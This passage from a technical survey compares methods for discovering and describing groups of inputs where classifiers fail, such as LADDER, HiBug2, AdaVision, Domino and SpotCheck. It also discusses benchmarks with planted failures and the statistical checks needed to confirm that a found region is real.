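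The last step avoids the base-rate fallacy because it includes the images that the classifier got right. Ghosh and colleagues applied LADDER to more than 200 classifiers and six data sets, three of photographs and three of medical images. For collapsed lungs, most of the retrieved sentences printed in the paper mention chest tubes, so LADDER found the same failure that a radiologist had noticed by reading through errors. For water birds, the sentences mention the ocean. In an artificial data set where a yellow box was always to the left of a red one in one class, GPT-4o correctly identified that the classifier depended on the boxes' positions, which a list of single words could not have expressed.

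LADDER's weak point is its test for absence. An X-ray can score low on similarity to "chest tube" because it has no tube, but also because it is blurred or otherwise unusual. The low-scoring group would then have a high error rate for reasons unrelated to tubes. GPT-4o's training data may also have contained the answers, since researchers had written for years about chest tubes and about water birds on land. The retrieved sentences offer some protection, because they mention tubes regardless of what was in that training data. LADDER also needs the classifier's activations, so black-box access is not enough.

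For data in a table, a language model can suggest failures from the column names alone. Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, argue that tools like SliceLine test so many combinations that some will look bad by chance, and that correcting for this makes real failures harder to detect. Their tool, SMART, asks a language model for a small number of likely failures, given the task and a summary of the data. The model gives a reason for each hypothesis and turns it into a condition on the columns. SMART then tests whether the classifier's accuracy on the matching rows differs significantly from its average. These are three of the hypotheses for a health data set:

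| Suspected group | Condition | Difference in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly patients | Age 72 or over | 19.4 points | Supported |
| Patients with several illnesses | Two or more comorbidities | 2.7 points | Not supported |
| Patients on conservative treatment | Treatment recorded as conservative | 20.0 points | Supported |

All three sound plausible, and only the data could show that the second was wrong. On new prostate cancer data, a simple classifier's accuracy in SMART's top group differed by 37 points from its accuracy elsewhere. The difference was 17 points when Rauba and colleagues skipped the check against data, and 26 points for SliceLine's top group. These are absolute differences, so the figures alone don't show whether the classifier did better or worse on these groups.

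The researchers also measured how often SMART misses a failure. They simulated data on reoffending with five columns (gender, race, age, income and education) and made some of a classifier's predictions random for certain groups. When there was one group, SMART never missed it, while SliceLine missed it 25% of the time. With three groups, SMART missed 38% of them and SliceLine missed 70%. This test suits SMART unusually well, because any language model would suggest groups based on race or age. If a classifier fails on records from one clinic's faulty scanner, nothing would lead the language model to suggest that clinic, but an exhaustive search might find it.

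SMART also depends on meaningful column names and on enough rows in each group. It costs less than 50 cents for 100 hypotheses, so an investigator could easily run it alongside an exhaustive search.

### Tags or sentences

A language model that accepts images can give photographs the attribute columns they lack, and *HiBug2* uses GPT to do this. It first prompts GPT for attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by having it contrast pairs of images. It then fixes a list of possible tags for each attribute and tags every image. Tagging 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 requests running at once. *HiBug2* searches for error-prone combinations of tags last, so every slice it finds already has a description.

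One test of HiBug2 used five ImageNet classes of bear, with 850 images of each. For a single classifier, it found 1,086 slices that each had at least ten images and an accuracy at least 20 points below the average. Each slice was defined by three tags. One slice suggests that the classifier confuses white teddy bears that aren't holding anything with polar bears. For another classifier, the tags showed that it tended to label black bears as sloth bears when the picture included something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

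The 1,086 failures are too many to act on individually, and they probably aren't separate. If the classifier fails on white teddy bears, then white and sitting, white and indoors, and many other combinations will also qualify as failures. The researchers tested this by training the classifier further on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 88% on that slice and from 84% to 86% on overlapping slices, but fell from 83% to 79% on other slices. They concluded that slices are not distinct bugs. The result fits that view, but it comes from only one slice, and the improvement on overlapping slices was small.

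Other slices are probably due to chance. The classifier was 78% accurate on separate test images. At that rate, about one in twenty randomly chosen groups of ten images would have an accuracy of 50% or less, which is low enough to qualify as a slice.

Wrong tags matter more than the paper suggests. In a slice of ten images, two wrongly tagged ones can shift the accuracy by 20 points, which is the whole margin. The paper's argument that a few wrong tags won't change a slice's average holds only for large slices.

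Tags can also be used to predict errors on images that aren't in the data. HiBug2 takes a known error slice and either swaps one tag for the most similar tag of the same attribute or asks GPT to suggest combinations likely to cause confusion. On the combinations it predicted for bears, the classifier's performance was 7.6% lower than usual with swapped tags and 18.4% lower with GPT's suggestions. For an object detector, the respective drops were 64.6% and 18.0%. The predictions were right on average, but the evidence for swapped tags on bears is weak.

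Tags can't capture some failures. For example, "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't specify whether a person or a parked car hides the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses longer descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The method is for object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and can miss an object or report one that isn't there.

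One language model lists situations that would make the task hard. It also suggests hypotheses based on descriptions of regions in the actual images. A second model, which accepts images, then answers yes or no to whether each object fits each hypothesis. The method turns its answer into a score:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Such models sometimes report things that aren't there. To guard against these false matches, Zhang and colleagues keep a hypothesis only if objects with higher scores are more likely to be errors. They consider scores above 0.5, fit a line to the errors in a window that slides along the scores, and require the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. The hypothesis "very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend. "Cars occluded severely by trees" had too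 few examples to test.

Choosing the steepest of many slopes makes a chance pattern more likely to pass. But a variant based on rank correlation did about as well, and its results held up after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

To evaluate the method, three researchers studied the errors of four detectors on about 12,000 images and wrote 21 hypotheses. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours finding objects that matched these hypotheses and another 21 about a related task.

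| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at ten | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Descriptions returned | 102 | 3,666 |
| Descriptions related to a known failure | 74% | 36% |
| Known failures that some description matched | 90% | 71% |

The much shorter list is probably the greatest practical advantage. The last two rows are less reliable because the language model that judged them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also proposed GH-ESD's hypotheses. The benchmark also replaced the detectors' predictions with correct ones outside the known failures, so there were fewer unrelated errors than in real use.

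Most of the success came from general knowledge. The precision at ten was 0.62 with only the hypotheses that the language model proposed from the task description, and 0.21 with only those based on the images. The benchmark may favour general knowledge because experts wrote its hypotheses, and they would tend to notice the same familiar difficulties. General knowledge seems to matter less on photographs with planted failures. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 1.00 for Domino and 0.86 for LADDER on water birds and land birds. On a harder collection, LADDER did better, with 0.32 to 0.54 compared with 0.24 to 0.27 for Domino.

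A language model can also generate a possible explanation for each error separately. In Yan, Xuan and colleagues' *VISLIX* (2025), one model asks another up to ten questions about the region around a detector's error, then writes an explanation. It combines the explanations for a cluster into a summary. The explanations can include details that no template would contain, such as barrels in a motorcycle's sidecar that a detector took for a car. They come only from errors, so the base-rate fallacy is a risk here too. *VISLIX* partly addresses this by estimating the detector's performance from nearby correct detections, and it lets experts type in their own hypothesis and see the figures for it.

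### Looking beyond the labelled data

If the labelled data contain no snow-covered signs, none of these methods can measure an error rate for them. The most troublesome failures are often those where the classifier is confident but wrong, because nobody has a reason to check its output. Researchers call these failures unknown unknowns.

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2015) describes a game that pays people to find web pages that a classifier, such as a hate speech detector, gets wrong. They earn the most for mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. People bring knowledge of the world that no clustering algorithm has. But they keep submitting whatever earns them money, so the share of errors among the submissions does not estimate any error rate. The game also produces only a list of mistakes, and someone still has to find a description that fits them.

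*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) instead searches a collection of unlabelled inputs that the classifier was confident about. The method divides the inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence, then repeatedly picks a group and asks a person to label an input from it. If ten labels from one group reveal three errors and ten from another reveal none, the method will mostly continue with the first group but occasionally return to the second, in case the first ten labels there missed its errors by chance. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, because a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") faces the same kind of choice. The method reduces the number of labels needed, but it can only find kinds of input that are in the collection.

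AdaVision, the tool that Gao and colleagues built, combines human judgement with a much larger collection:

1. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from a public collection of five billion.
2. The classifier or detector under test processes the images. The user marks some results as passes or failures, or as "off-topic" if the image doesn't match or isn't realistic for the application.
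3. AdaVision combines the embeddings of up to three marked images, preferably failures, with the embedding of the description, and retrieves images close to the result.
4. The user repeats this and refines the description as a pattern emerges. GPT-3 suggests further descriptions, for example by listing conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see.

Forty people with graduate training in machine learning or a related field tried the tool for 15 to 20 minutes. They found nearly twice as many failures as they did with a version that only searched for the typed description. Twelve found at least two distinct failures with the tool, compared with one using the simpler version. One classifier predicted a microwave when a picture showed only a kitchen counter, and a cauldron when a picture showed a witch's hat.

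The tool steers towards failures, so the error rate during the search is much higher than the error rate across all images that match the description. To estimate the latter, Gao and colleagues retrieved new images for each final description, excluding any that users had already seen, and labelled the first 50 that matched. They did the same for Domino's descriptions, except the nonsensical ones. In the table, ViT-H/14 is a large, highly accurate classifier, and ResNet-50 is an older, smaller one.

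| Source of the description | Errors of ViT-H/14 | Errors of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the class only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, with templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, with captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| People using AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision's users had tested only ViT-H/14, yet their descriptions also identified serious failures of ResNet-50. These are real failure regions by any of the thresholds used so far. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Domino, which had only ImageNet's validation images, while AdaVision's users could search billions of images. But it shows that a description based on a small set of errors needs testing on new images before anyone relies on it.

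### Generating the images

Some descriptions match very few existing photographs. An image generator can produce as many matching images as needed, and it lets the investigator change one part of the description at a time. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, use this to find failures without a labelled test set, because the label is already part of the description given to the generator.

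In one method, researchers first generate plain images, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and record the classifier's error rate. A captioning model then describes the misclassified images, sometimes after clustering. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background. The researchers treat each caption as a hypothesis about when the classifier fails, and test it by generating new images from it. Finally, they try the caption's sentences one by one to see which matters, which in the fly example was the one about the flower.

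| Object | Added description | Error rate without it | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | The background is green | 0.11% | 0.64% |
| Fly | It is on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% |
| Crayfish | It is in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% |

At each step, Wiles and colleagues generated images until the classifier had made one particular mistake 20 times, such as calling a fly a bee. The classifier made this mistake on only 0.0014% of plain images of flies, so they would have needed about 1.4 million images, more than any collection of real photographs could have provided.

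The paper also reports that the flower made this mistake 497 times as common, but the rate with the flower was still only 0.72%. The overall gap for flies on flowers is 3.6 points, and the classifier gets 96% of them right. None of the three descriptions would meet a threshold of ten points. Such small gaps can still matter if a rare mistake has serious consequences, and they may help show what the classifier relies on.

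### When a new input fails because it is odd

A classifier can misclassify a generated or retrieved image for reasons unrelated to the description. The generator may have drawn the object badly, the search may have returned a cartoon, or the images may look different from the classifier's training images. A 30% error rate on new images of night scenes would then be weak evidence that darkness causes the errors.

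Comparing new images with other new images from the same source removes much of this problem. Suppose the pedestrian classifier is wrong on 5% of its own test set, 15% of web images in general, and 38% of night scenes from the web. The gap between night scenes and web images in general is 23 points. Comparing the night scenes with the test set instead would give a gap of 33 points, 10 of which come from the change of source.

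Gao and colleagues' results show how much the choice of baseline matters. ViT-H/14 had an error rate of 11.5% on ImageNet's own validation images, though errors were defined differently there. Compared with that figure, images found using Domino's descriptions seem easier than average, but errors on them are about six times as common as on images retrieved by class name, where the rate was 1.3%. Gao and colleagues describe Domino's rates as close to the baselines. That is too harsh for this classifier, although a gap of six or seven points would still fall short of most thresholds.

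The method of Wiles and colleagues includes the same comparison, since both columns of error rates come from one generator. The low rates for plain images also show that the classifier doesn't generally struggle with generated images. But the generator may still have trouble drawing flies on flowers, even if it draws flies well otherwise. It learned from real photographs, in which the insect on a flower is often a bee, so it may sometimes draw a bee when asked for a fly. The classifier would then be right to call it a bee. If this happened once in 139 images, it would account for the entire 0.72%.

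To rule this out, someone has to look at the images. In AdaVision, a user can label a picture "off-topic" to discard it if it doesn't show a stop sign. However, users see the classifier's output when they decide, and they may be quicker to call an image unrealistic if it doesn't support their hypothesis. It would be safer to have other people label the new images without seeing the request or the prediction, and to keep only the images whose labels match the request.

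Repeating the test with images from another source helps guard against problems specific to one collection or generator. Gao and colleagues used Google Image Search to collect more images for the AdaVision descriptions. ViT-H/14 was wrong on 23% of these, compared with 27% of the original collection, so most of the failure persisted. Wiles and colleagues report that the failures they found also occurred with other generators and with real photographs from Google.

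Even a failure that passes these checks may be caused by something that accompanies the snow, such as poor light. Pairs of images that differ only in the snow can separate the two causes. Generating such pairs is easier than collecting photographs from the internet, as Stock and Cisse had to do for basketball players. The region exists if the detector fails on real signs that fit the description, whatever the cause.

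The error rate on new images still applies only to the source they came from. CLIP returns the images closest to a phrase, which tend to be the clearest examples of it, and a generator produces images typical of its training data. To learn how often a detector will miss snow-covered signs on a particular city's roads, an investigator needs a random sample of such signs from those roads.

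## How often the methods find failures planted in advance

Measuring what share of a classifier's failures a method finds requires a complete list of those failures, which ordinary classifiers don't have. Suppose annotators recorded 20 yes-or-no attributes for every street photograph, such as whether it shows rain or a parked car. Combining up to three of them gives 9,920 descriptions to check, and the classifier could still fail on something that none of the attributes records. *HiBug2* states that "error slices have no ground truths." False alarms are just as hard to count, because a group of images that matches no known failure may be meaningless, or it may be a failure that nobody had noticed.

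Researchers solve part of this problem by planting failures. They choose a region, such as photographs of zebras, and train a classifier in a way that should make it do badly there. After checking that it does, they run the search method without revealing the region and compare the groups it returns with the region they chose. This shows how often the method finds planted failures, but researchers still can't count false alarms if the classifier may also have failures that nobody planted.

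### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues published a large benchmark of this kind with Domino in 2022. It has 1,235 settings, each with a data set, a classifier trained on it and at least one planted slice. Of these, 984 use photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Each setting imitates one of three common causes of failure:

- Rare slices (202 settings): one kind of input makes up only 1% to 10% of its class.
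- Correlated slices (706 settings): the class tends to occur together with another attribute, as collapsed lungs do with chest drains. The slice consists of the exceptions, which here are collapsed lungs without a drain and other X-rays with one.
- Mislabelled slices (327 settings): between 1% and 30% of the labels for one kind of input are wrong.

The main score is again precision at ten, which is calculated from only a group's ten top-ranked inputs. When a method returns several groups, the benchmark scores the one that best matches the planted slice. Domino, the best method of 2022, identified 36% of the slices, while earlier methods identified no more than 23%.

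This scoring is lenient. A group whose top ten images are all night scenes gets a perfect score, even if it leaves out the other 190 night scenes in the data. Choosing the best match also lets chance raise the score. If a slice makes up 10% of the data and a method returns 25 random groups of ten images, there is an 84% chance that at least one group scores 0.3 or more.

In the tests of different embeddings, the classifier's own activations scored almost 15 points lower than CLIP on photographs. They trailed BiT, a network trained without any text, by about as much, so CLIP's training on text can't explain the gap. When the researchers simulated the classifier's predictions, however, CLIP averaged 0.57, compared with about 0.48 for BiT and 0.34 for a network with random weights. The random network's score suggests that the labels and predictions contribute a good deal of the score even when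 the embedding is poor.

With CLIP as the embedding, Domino's clustering averaged 0.64 on rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, about twice the score of the next-best method. On correlated slices, it scored lower than a baseline that returns each cell of the confusion matrix as a group. This is probably because the two error cells already roughly match the two halves of the planted slice, leaving little for clustering to improve. For example, a classifier that treats a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung will miss collapsed lungs without drains and raise false alarms on other X-rays with drains.

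The baseline's win on correlated slices matters because they account for more than half of the photograph settings. An investigator who suspects that a classifier relies on a misleading attribute should probably look through the missed cases and the false alarms separately before trying a more elaborate method.

### SpotCheck

To count false alarms as well, Plumb and colleagues created SpotCheck (2022, revised 2023), a benchmark in which they control everything that varies in the images. It generates pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text. The shapes vary in features such as size, colour and texture, and the classifier must detect whether a picture contains a square.

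Each of the 100 test configurations has six to eight varying features and one to three planted failures. Five to seven features define each failure, for example, blue striped squares with orange text on a speckled background. Plumb and colleagues gave every training image that matched a planted failure the wrong label. The resulting classifiers were almost always wrong on matching images and about 99% accurate on the rest, which practically rules out other failures.

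They then defined success more strictly than precision at ten does. For a returned group G and a planted region R:

- G belongs to R if at least 80% of the images in G are in R.
- A method finds R if the groups that belong to R together contain at least 80% of R.
- The discovery rate is the share of planted regions that the method finds.
- The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted region.

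Suppose someone had planted the failure on the 200 night scenes and a method returned three groups that don't overlap. Group A has 100 images, including 90 night scenes. Group B has 90 images, including 80 night scenes, and group C has 50 images, including five night scenes. A and B belong to the region because their precision is 90% and 89%. Together they contain 170 of the 200 night scenes, or 85%, so the method has found the region. The discovery rate is 1, and the false discovery rate is one in three because group C doesn't belong to the region. If the method had returned only A, it would have missed the region because it covered only 45% of it, even with a perfect precision at ten.

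Plumb and colleagues calculated the false discovery rate only over the top-ranked groups needed to reach the discovery rate, so groups ranked lower did not count. They also left out configurations in which a method found nothing. A user who reads the whole list may therefore see more meaningless groups than the low false discovery rates in the table suggest.

The table also includes a second experiment, on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Barlow is an earlier method that divides the images with a decision tree.

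| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

For COCO, Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, again with wrong labels for regions such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Some classifiers did well on these regions anyway, so the team kept only the 65 of 90 configurations in which recall was at least 20 points lower inside every planted region than outside it. They could not calculate a false discovery rate, because classifiers trained on real photographs probably also have failures that nobody planted.

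All four methods did much worse on the photographs, even though the team had lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. Plumb and colleagues warn against using the rates for shapes to predict performance on realistic data. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO is uncertain, because each rate has a standard error of about 0.05. A smaller experiment used another photograph collection. Its planted regions were kinds of bird, such as chickens or eagles, and a method had to cover only 30% of a region. Discovery rates ranged from 0.39 for Barlow to 0.61 for PlaneSpot.

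### What makes a failure harder to find

In SpotCheck, every method found a smaller share of the failures when there were more of them. Plumb and colleagues found the same on COCO when they compared classifiers with one, two and three planted failures of similar breadth. They think the results from Domino's benchmark may be too optimistic because it plants only one failure per classifier.

One reason is that the methods tend to merge separate failures into one group. Plumb and colleagues found that 57% of the images in the planted regions PlaneSpot missed were in merged groups, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. They then looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten configurations where merging was worst. In eight, a person could easily tell the regions apart, so the merging came from the clustering rather than the embedding.

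Narrow failures are also harder to find. Each additional feature in a SpotCheck description roughly halves the number of matching images. Methods other than Spotlight found fewer of the regions defined by more features, and on COCO all four did worse on regions like "elephants with people" than on regions like "zebras". All the methods were also less likely to find a failure that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture.

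The settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 separate configurations where they knew the answers:

| Method | Setting | Discovery rates |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Minimum size of 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 4% of the data | 0.49, 0.88, 0.88, 0.48 |
| Domino | γ of 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0.48, 0.72, 0.70, 0.60 |
| PlaneSpot | Confidence weight of 0, 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1 | 0.57, 0.95, 0.88, 0.87 |

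A user with an ordinary classifier can't make such a table, because it requires knowing the failures in advance. There also may not be one right setting. Spotlight did equally well on average with minimum sizes of 1% and 2%, but its success at finding narrower and broader failures differed considerably between the two. Since a classifier can have both narrow and broad failures, it makes sense to run the search with several settings, although this produces more groups to check.

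### Newer results on the same benchmarks

Later methods have scored higher. Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on three kinds of data and three kinds of slice, and InfEmbed scored higher in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was mislabelled slices in the brain recordings, where Domino scored 0.90 and InfEmbed 0.81. Yu and colleagues tested their manifold compactness method on the 886 publicly available settings of Domino's benchmark, all of which use photographs. The table shows both papers' precision-at-ten results for photographs.

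| Method | Reported by | Rare | Correlated | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfEmbed | Wang and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Domino | Wang and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Manifold compactness | Yu and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Domino | Yu and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Spotlight | Yu and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| PlaneSpot | Yu and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

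Domino's scores differ by about 0.1 between the two papers, as much as several of the differences between methods, so the table can't show whether InfEmbed or manifold compactness is better. Success on one benchmark also may not carry over to another, since PlaneSpot came first in SpotCheck and last here.

Wang and colleagues also tried InfEmbed on a version of SpotCheck with fewer features. InfEmbed's discovery rate was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for PlaneSpot, but the standard error was 0.09, so this is no real evidence of an improvement. InfEmbed's false discovery rate was 0.15, the highest of the five methods.

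Other comparisons contradict each other. Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER beats Domino, especially on medical images, where LADDER's precision at ten was about 50% higher than that of the methods they compared it with. But Zhang and colleagues found that Domino beat LADDER on two of the same photograph collections. One is Waterbirds, which shows water birds and land birds, usually against a background that matches the bird. The other is the celebrity photographs, where Domino scored 0.90 and LADDER 0.85.

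### CB-SLICE and the case for purity

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the newest comparisons. Its method works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The method changes the predicted concepts one at a time to see which ones affect the predicted class most. It then clusters the misclassified images by their scores for these concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

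This requires concept labels for the training data and far more than black-box access to the model. But the description then uses the same concepts as the model's prediction, instead of phrases from a separate network. In one cluster, the model had classified land birds as water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so the size error had a large effect on the predicted class.

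Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four data sets with two known failures each. In MNIST-Sum, which they built, the model adds two handwritten digits. They coloured 90% of the pictures of 1 and 1 red, so that the model would learn to depend on the colour, and kept few pictures of 2 and 2.

They report precision at ten and also purity, the share of the whole matching group that belongs to the planted region. These are the results when the two parts of the model were trained together:

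| Data set | Planted failures | CB-SLICE: top ten | CB-SLICE: purity | Domino: top ten | Domino: purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds over water, water birds over land | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1 and 1 without red, 2 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

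Purity is a useful addition to the top-ten score because a group's top ten images may not represent the rest. On MetaShift, Domino's top ten images were nearly as good as CB-SLICE's, but most of the images further down Domino's groups were not from the planted failures. Spotlight scored no higher than 0.13 on either measure on any of the four data sets.

However, the comparison favours CB-SLICE because that method clusters only misclassified images, which Konforti and colleagues think is probably why it did so well. If most of a model's errors come from the planted regions, even a random group of errors will be fairly pure. The comparison leaves out the natural check, which is to score the error cells of the confusion matrix, as Eyuboglu and colleagues did. That baseline could do well here, because all of the planted failures except 2 and 2 are correlated slices.

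Konforti and colleagues considered measuring completeness instead of purity. Completeness is highest when all the images from a planted region are in the same group. They argue that this favours the wrong result, because one broad region can contain several failures. For example, failures on young blond men and on blond men with rosy cheeks might need different remedies, and a single group would hide the difference. They accept that purity can favour many small groups, but consider this desirable.

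The argument is a good reason not to require a single group, but coverage is still worth measuring. A group of one image is perfectly pure if the image belongs to the region, but the user learns almost nothing from it. Small pure groups can also mislead. Plumb and colleagues point to examples from Domino's paper in which the planted regions were people wearing glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people, but Domino returned men wearing glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women. Every image could be in the right region, yet a user might conclude that the classifier's failures depend on gender.

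SpotCheck's discovery rate avoids both problems because several pure groups can cover a region together. Konforti and colleagues could have reported this rate alongside purity without penalising CB-SLICE for splitting a region into parts.

Konforti and colleagues give Domino scores between 0.53 and 0.72 on Waterbirds, depending on the model, far below the 1.00 that Zhang and colleagues give. Different data may explain some of the gap. In the official validation set, the link between bird and background doesn't hold, so exceptions are common. Konforti and colleagues replaced this set with images from the training data, where exceptions are rare, so Domino had fewer examples of the failure to work with. This is probably closer to what a user would face.

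CB-SLICE also returned groups that matched none of the planted failures. In one group from MNIST-Sum, the model had treated a 3 on the right as a 2. This looks like a real failure, but no score could count it as a success because it wasn't planted. Konforti and colleagues judged such groups only by looking at examples.

### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

These scores matter to users only if methods that find planted failures also find natural ones. Plumb and colleagues call it an open question whether the two kinds differ. Planting a failure by training on wrong labels probably makes the region unusually easy to find.

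The most obvious difference is how often the classifiers fail in the region to be found. SpotCheck's classifiers get nearly everything wrong inside a planted region, while the pedestrian classifier gets 70% of night scenes right. Its errors are much less concentrated, which makes them harder to find with a method that searches for concentrated errors.

Wrong labels may also change what the classifier learns. It has to recognise blue striped squares with orange text to be wrong on them and right on all other squares. Its activations should then separate those squares from the rest, which helps methods like PlaneSpot that use activations. A classifier that fails on night scenes because its training data had too few of them does not have to learn to distinguish them from other scenes.

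The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. When Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP with the classifier's own activations in Domino, its discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80. Eyuboglu and colleagues found the opposite in their benchmark, where at most 30% of a slice's labels were wrong. But CLIP is also poorly suited to SpotCheck's pictures of simple shapes, so the way the failures were planted may explain only part of the difference.

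Plumb and colleagues tried gentler ways of planting failures in 50 configurations:

| What they did to the region's training images | Configurations where it worked |
|---|---|
| Gave all of them the wrong label | 50 |
| Flipped each label with a probability of 50% | 36 |
| Flipped each label with a probability of 30% | 5 |
| Left the images out | 0 |

The last row is the most troubling because SpotCheck could not reproduce failures caused by a shortage of training examples, which is one of the most familiar explanations for natural failures, including those on darker-skinned women. Its shapes are probably so simple that a classifier correctly classifies combinations it has never seen. Domino's benchmark includes rare slices, but Eyuboglu and colleagues kept only the settings where accuracy was at least ten points lower on the slice, so it leaves out subtler failures.

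Natural failures can also have less definite edges than planted ones, whose exact boundaries researchers define by annotations. Plumb and colleagues examined a classifier that had trouble with baseball gloves in images with people but no baseball field. Its confidence fell gradually towards this region of the map, and many neighbouring images did show baseball fields.

Even so, the annotated region may not be where the classifier actually fails. Earlier researchers concluded that an ImageNet classifier relies on people's hands to recognise a tench, a kind of fish, which implies that it fails when nobody is holding the fish. Plumb and colleagues found that it did about as well on tench in nets as on tench in people's hands, and that the drop in accuracy came from tench underwater. Likewise, a classifier trained on mislabelled photographs could fail on only part of the planted region, and a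 method that returned exactly that part might get a low score for coverage.

Such unfair scoring can make benchmarks underestimate methods as well as overestimate them. A method is penalised for finding natural failures that nobody planted, and combinations of five to seven features may be narrower than many failures that matter in practice. But researchers working with real images can plant only what the annotations record, and Yu and colleagues object that this overlooks other patterns. It may also favour embeddings like CLIP, because captions often mention the attributes that annotators record.

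Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is a partial check on results with planted failures, since its regions come from natural mistakes by object detectors. FACTS, a clustering method that first exaggerates a classifier's reliance on misleading attributes, scored 1.00 on Waterbirds but only 0.28 on this benchmark. The drop is partly because natural failures are harder to find, but also because FACTS was designed for classifiers. To adapt it, Zhang and colleagues had to count a whole image as wrong if any box in it was wrong. Because experts wrote the benchmark's list of failures, it can't measure how often a method misses failures that experts overlook. Johnson and colleagues also used a classifier's natural errors, and had people judge the groups that the methods returned.

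## Whether a found region is real, and what an empty result shows

Without planted failures to check against, an investigator can report a region where the classifier does no worse than elsewhere, or miss a region where it does do worse. Demanding stronger evidence makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

### How a search exaggerates failures

Slice discovery methods look for errors, so the groups they return tend to look worse than they are. For example, a classifier may be 90% accurate on images of zebras with people, but if a method returns only the images it got wrong, its accuracy on that group looks like 0%. Plumb and colleagues note that some evaluations measured only the error rate of the returned groups, which gives higher scores to methods that exaggerate more.

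The other reason is chance. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 5% on every kind of image, and someone checks 1,000 separate groups of 100 images. The average group contains five errors, but each group has a 0.43% chance of containing 12 or more, so about four of the 1,000 will. The classifier seems to fail more than twice as often as usual on those four, and they will be at the top of a list sorted by error rate. On new images of the same kinds, the classifier's error rate would fall back to about 5%.

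Large groups and a high threshold give some protection against chance findings. In a group of 100 images, a gap of more than 20 points would take at least 26 errors, which practically never happens by chance. But in a group of ten, three errors are enough, and about 12 of 1,000 such groups would have at least that many by chance.

### Confirmation on held-out data

The usual way to check whether a region is real is to test it on held-out data, meaning labelled data used neither to train the classifier nor to search for the region. Without changing the region's description, the investigator finds every held-out input that fits it and counts the classifier's errors. Luck that made a group look bad during the search does not carry over to new inputs.

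This also solves the zebra problem, but only if the investigator decides which inputs belong to the region without using the classifier's mistakes. Domino needs the label and the prediction to assign an image to a cluster, and PlaneSpot needs the confidence in the correct class. Applying the same clusters to held-out images would again collect mostly images the classifier gets wrong. Defining the region by a description in words, or by a boundary that depends only on an embedding computed without labels, avoids this.

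Suppose the investigator of the pedestrian classifier searches one half of the test set, then checks the 100 night scenes in the other half and finds that the classifier is wrong on 30 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 22% to 40%. The classifier does worse at night, and the region would pass a threshold of ten points. But a gap of more than 20 points requires an error rate above 25%, and the interval includes lower values, so the investigator can't tell whether the gap is that large.

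Held-out data also stops providing an independent test if a description fails and the investigator rewords it and tries again on the same images, because those images have then become part of the search.

### Correcting for the number of tests

Testing several regions on the held-out data again raises the probability of a false report by chance. The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable probability of a false report, usually 5%, by the number of tests. The table shows its effect on groups of 100 images when the classifier's usual error rate is 5%.

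| Groups tested | Errors needed to report a group | Chance of detecting a true error rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94% |
| 5 | 12 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 43% |

The main argument for splitting the data is that an investigator who searches 1,000 groups in one half and tests the best five on the other half has to correct for only five tests.

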